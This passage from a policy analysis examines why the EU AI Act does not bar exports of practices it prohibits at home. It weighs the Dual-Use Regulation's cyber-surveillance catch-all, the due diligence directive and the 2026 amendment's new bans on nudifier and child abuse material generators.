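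The negotiators could have done all of this in the ten weeks between the September note and the December trilogue, though they spent much of that time on police use of biometrics and on rules for general-purpose AI models. The legal objection is the only reason on record for dropping the clause. It was a good reason to redraft the clause and add a legal basis rather than delete it, but row 113b contains no attempt at a redraft.

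## Criticism, export controls and the amended Act, 2024 to 2026

Rights groups criticised the export gap at each stage of the Act's adoption, usually in a sentence or two of a longer list of complaints. Amnesty International objected in *EU*, its statement on the December 2023 political deal, that lawmakers had not banned exports of harmful AI, "including for social scoring, which would be illegal in the EU". Amnesty adviser Mher Hakobyan repeated the complaint in *EU* (2024), after the Parliament's final vote that March.

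The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition campaigns on the surveillance of migrants, and its members include EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and Amnesty. In its statement on the March vote, it also criticised the Act for not addressing how AI from EU companies affects people outside the EU. A month later, Ella Jakubowska, EDRi's head of policy, told Computer Weekly that "the lack of application of the rules to tech exports" showed limited thinking (*EU's AI Act fails to protect the rule of law*). When the bans took effect in February 2025, AlgorithmWatch called the gap a "dangerous loophole".

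These groups' demands differ. Amnesty asks for an export ban and much wider bans inside the EU. AlgorithmWatch's complaint covers only systems that Article 5 already prohibits. Jakubowska's remark, taken literally, would also extend the Act's other rules to exports, so a company selling recruitment software in Brazil would have to meet the EU's high-risk requirements. The coalition's list of next steps covers documenting harm and resisting new surveillance laws but contains no proposal on exports.

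### How EU export controls work

The main reply to the critics is that exports belong in export-control law. The legal-basis objection of 2023 rested on the same idea. The EU's Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821) is such a law, and it governs exports of goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. It covers electronic transfers as well as shipments, so sending a foreign customer software by download counts as an export.

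The Regulation's main tool is a control list, Annex I. A company needs a licence to export a listed item, normally from the authorities of its own member state. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explained in October 2024 that the list follows decisions of the Wassenaar Arrangement and other international export-control groups. The list has gained five categories of cyber-surveillance tools since 2013, including systems for intercepting telecommunications and tools for operating spyware.

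Face recognition is not on the list. According to SIPRI, all the surveillance tools on it were designed for police and intelligence agencies. Governments have avoided listing products with ordinary civilian uses because they fear disrupting trade in legitimate cybersecurity tools. A similar worry applies to face recognition, since much the same technology can unlock a phone and identify a protester in a crowd.

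Article 5 of the Regulation is a partial answer to that worry. (It has nothing to do with Article 5 of the AI Act.) It is a "catch-all", meaning that it can require a licence for an unlisted item because of how the customer intends to use it. It applies to cyber-surveillance items intended for use in connection with internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. There are two ways to trigger it:

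1. The national authority informs the exporter that the items "are or may be intended" for such a use. The exporter then needs a licence.
2. The exporter's own checks make it aware that the items are intended for such a use. It must then notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence.

Article 5(3) lets member states go further and require a licence when an exporter merely has grounds for suspicion. A notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) collects such national measures. Member states may also control other unlisted items on human rights grounds. The national lists of Germany and Spain, for example, include systems that store surveillance data. France could therefore require a licence for exports of police face recognition without waiting for new EU legislation.

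### What counts as cyber-surveillance

The catch-all applies only to items "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance" of people by tracking, gathering or analysing data from computer or telecommunications systems. In October 2024 the European Commission published non-binding guidance on this definition, the *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (Council of the European Union, 2024), which the member states had approved in the Council.

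Under the guidelines, a product is "specially designed" if it was developed mainly for covert surveillance, though it may have other uses. Surveillance is covert when people cannot objectively expect it. Video cameras fall outside the definition, even high-resolution ones that film public spaces, because they do not collect data from information or telecommunication systems. A complete system that combines cameras with AI might qualify.

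A short section of the guidelines covers face and emotion recognition. These technologies do not qualify automatically, since they also serve purposes such as authentication. Software that can monitor or analyse stored video "could fall within the scope", but the exporter must still examine whether it was specially designed for covert surveillance.

SIPRI doubts that this would cover many of the most worrying uses, because the footage often comes from visible cameras. The guidelines partly address this concern by accepting that surveillance in a public place can be covert if someone diverts the data to purposes unknown to the people filmed. A passenger who notices a camera in a station may expect a guard to watch the screen, but not expect software to identify her and record where she goes. The "main purpose" test is probably harder to meet, because a manufacturer can nearly always describe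 face recognition as a tool for identifying people.

### A sale to the Shanghai police

Suppose a French company now received an order like the one Morpho won in 2015, for software that lets the Shanghai police search recorded footage for faces. The software is not on the control list, so the company would not automatically need a licence unless another feature, such as its encryption, is listed. EU sanctions do not obviously block the sale either. In 2024 they restricted exports of certain surveillance equipment to Belarus, Iran, Myanmar, Syria and Venezuela, but the guidelines do not mention any such measure against China.

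The company must then decide whether its software is a cyber-surveillance item. The software analyses stored video, which counts towards classifying it as one. But the company may argue, as IDEMIA did about the original sale, that the software helps detectives after a crime. If it concludes in good faith that covert surveillance was not the main purpose, it does not have to notify the French authorities, who may never hear of the sale.

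If the software does qualify, the next step is to establish what the company knows about the customer's plans. The guidelines list warning signs, including marketing that mentions covert surveillance, past misuse of a similar product, and a buyer with obvious ties to a government that has a record of repression. The last of these would apply to a Chinese police force. But "aware" means positive knowledge of the intended misuse, and a theoretical risk is not enough. A company holding a signed statement that the police will use the software only to investigate crimes could plausibly claim to lack such knowledge. However, the guidelines require exporters to take steps to find out, so the company cannot simply avoid asking.

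The French authorities can require a licence if the software *may* be intended for repression, which is a lower threshold than the one for the company's own duty. They can then refuse the licence after weighing the human rights risks. They could stop the sale most easily at this point, if they learn of it in time. Sales through resellers make that less likely, although the guidelines tell exporters to check distributors as well as final users.

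The Axis cameras that went to Guilin would not reach even this stage, because the guidelines exclude cameras. So export controls could have stopped some, but not most, of the sales that Amnesty documented.

### Where the two laws overlap

Export controls and the AI Act cover rather different products. The table shows the likely result for six products, assuming no national rule goes further than the Regulation.

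| Product and customer | Does the AI Act forbid the sale in the EU? | Could the catch-all reach a sale abroad? |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition for recorded footage, police | No | Yes, if covert surveillance was its main purpose and the police intend serious abuse |
| Live face recognition, police | No; it restricts use | Same, but visible cameras make "covert" harder to show |
| Tool for scraping faces into a recognition database, police | Yes | Quite plausibly, since people do not expect the collection |
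| Social scoring, government | Yes, if the scores lead to unjustified or unrelated penalties | Only if covert surveillance was its main purpose |
| Emotion recognition, schools | Yes, apart from medical and safety uses | Very unlikely |
| App that makes fake nude images, consumers | Yes, since 2 December 2026 | No; it does not monitor anyone |

The Lyon firm's sale of classroom software to a foreign education ministry is the clearest case of the export gap. Pupils can see the camera, and the firm designed the software to measure attention. To restrict the sale, a licensing authority would also have to treat monitoring pupils' attention as internal repression or a serious violation of human rights. It might do so if the ministry used the scores to punish pupils from a minority, but is unlikely to otherwise.

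The reply that exports belong in export-control law is therefore right about where a rule should go, but the existing rules are inadequate for most of the practices that the AI Act prohibits.

### The licensing record

Member states received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). They issued 293 authorisations and 13 refusals, refusing about 4% of the cases they decided. In 2023 they issued 330 authorisations and 20 refusals, refusing about 6%. Telecommunications interception systems, which are on the control list, accounted for 233 of the 2024 applications, so at most 87 could have involved face recognition, and the true number is probably far lower. SIPRI described use of the catch-all as "limited to date" and thought exporters were unsure how to apply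 it. Businesses had asked for concrete examples and case studies, but the final guidelines do not contain any.

A low refusal rate does not prove that the authorities are careless, since many customers may be police forces in democracies and exporters may not apply when they expect a refusal. The individual cases are more troubling. Human Rights Watch (2026) obtained records showing exports of intrusion software, interception systems or both from Bulgaria to Azerbaijan in 2022, and of interception systems from Poland to Rwanda in 2023. In June, Human Rights Watch (2026) described Bulgarian licences from 2018 to 2023 for technology from the surveillance company Circles, with Azerbaijan and Bahrain among the destinations. A licence does not prove delivery, and Circles did not reply to the group's questions.

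None of these cases concerns face recognition. But if national authorities approve listed surveillance tools for governments with poor records, they probably cannot be relied on to stop unlisted software under the catch-all's vaguer test.

The European Commission told Human Rights Watch that member states are "solely responsible for licensing decisions". The Commission presents its January 2024 guidelines on collecting licensing data as an improvement in transparency, but Human Rights Watch argues that they undermine the Regulation's transparency requirements (Quartz, 2026).

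The Regulation provides for an evaluation of the catch-all after 10 September 2024, and in January 2024 the Commission proposed an early evaluation of the whole law. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported in May that the Commission planned to begin this evaluation in September 2026. The organisation wants the EU to use it to strengthen due diligence and transparency. SIPRI suggests clarifying what the catch-all covers. For face recognition, the most useful change would be to drop or loosen the requirement that the product's main purpose be covert surveillance.

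### The due diligence directive

Another possible route is the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (2024/1760), which obliges large companies to identify and address harm to human rights in their operations and supply chains. On the sales side, though, it covers only business partners that distribute, transport or store a product for the company, not what customers do with the product. It also excludes the distribution of products subject to the Dual-Use Regulation once the authorities have approved the export.

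Someone harmed by exported software could argue that selling to an abusive police force is part of a company's own operations, which the directive covers. But that reading would make the directive's limit on the sales side largely pointless. The UN Guiding Principles are broader on this point but not binding.

In early 2026 the EU cut back the directive, which now applies to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million. These companies do not have to comply until July 2029. The new thresholds exclude nearly every specialised software firm. This makes little difference to the export gap, because the original directive did not cover customers' use of a product either.

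### The amended AI Act

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, mainly to delay and simplify the rules on high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) rewrites two paragraphs of Article 2 and adds another. It does not change Article 2(1) or the definitions of "placing on the market" and "putting into service", and its recitals do not mention exports.

Nine organisations, including Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and Amnesty, object to the amendment in EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026). They raise exports twice, in the summary and in a passage on unresolved gaps, where they write that EU companies can export systems they may not sell at home, "profiting from human rights violations abroad". Their account of the negotiations mostly concerns delays, industrial machinery and weaker transparency duties, and mentions no attempt to add an export clause.

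Legislators added two prohibitions to Article 5. One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks these bans if producing such material is the system's intended purpose, or if it is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks them only by using a system to produce such material.

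The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026 with the same maximum fines as the other bans, although the lower of the two limits applies to small and medium-sized companies (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

Like most of the original list, both entries prohibit placing such systems on the market, putting them into service and using them. A company in the EU can therefore build a "nudifier" app and sell it outside the EU without breaching the Act, provided it keeps the app off the EU market. Criminal law may still apply, especially to child sexual abuse material, but for fake nude images of adults, the legislators have slightly widened the gap between what the Act bans inside the EU and what it lets companies export.

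An export ban would also be easier to enforce for nudifiers than for emotion recognition, because an authority can judge a nudifier largely by its purpose and safeguards before anyone buys it, without investigating what kind of organisation the customer runs.

### Whether the annual review can reach exports

EDRi and its partners also object to how the legislators added the new bans. They argue that the changes should have gone through Article 112 of the Act, which they say allows the Commission to propose changes to the prohibitions every year. More precisely, Article 112(1) requires the Commission to assess once a year whether the list needs amending and to report its findings to the Parliament and the Council.

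The Commission cannot change the list of bans in Article 5 on its own, because Article 5 is not among the provisions that Article 97 allows it to supplement or amend by delegated act. Any new ban needs ordinary legislation, such as the 2026 amendment. The groups have a stronger case when they complain that the new bans were rushed and that the people affected had too little say.

The annual review is poorly suited to closing the export gap because it covers which practices belong on the list of prohibited practices, while the gap comes from Article 2(1) and the definitions. Even if legislators added "export" to the acts forbidden in Article 5, a firm that sold only outside the EU could still argue that Article 2(1) leaves it outside the Act.

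The Commission must also evaluate the Act as a whole by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that. This evaluation can cover Article 2, and the Commission may attach a proposal to amend it. The Commission can also propose changes sooner, as it did when it proposed the 2026 amendment before most of the Act had begun to apply. That amendment cites only Article 114 of the treaty, on the internal market, but an export ban would probably also need Article 207, on trade.
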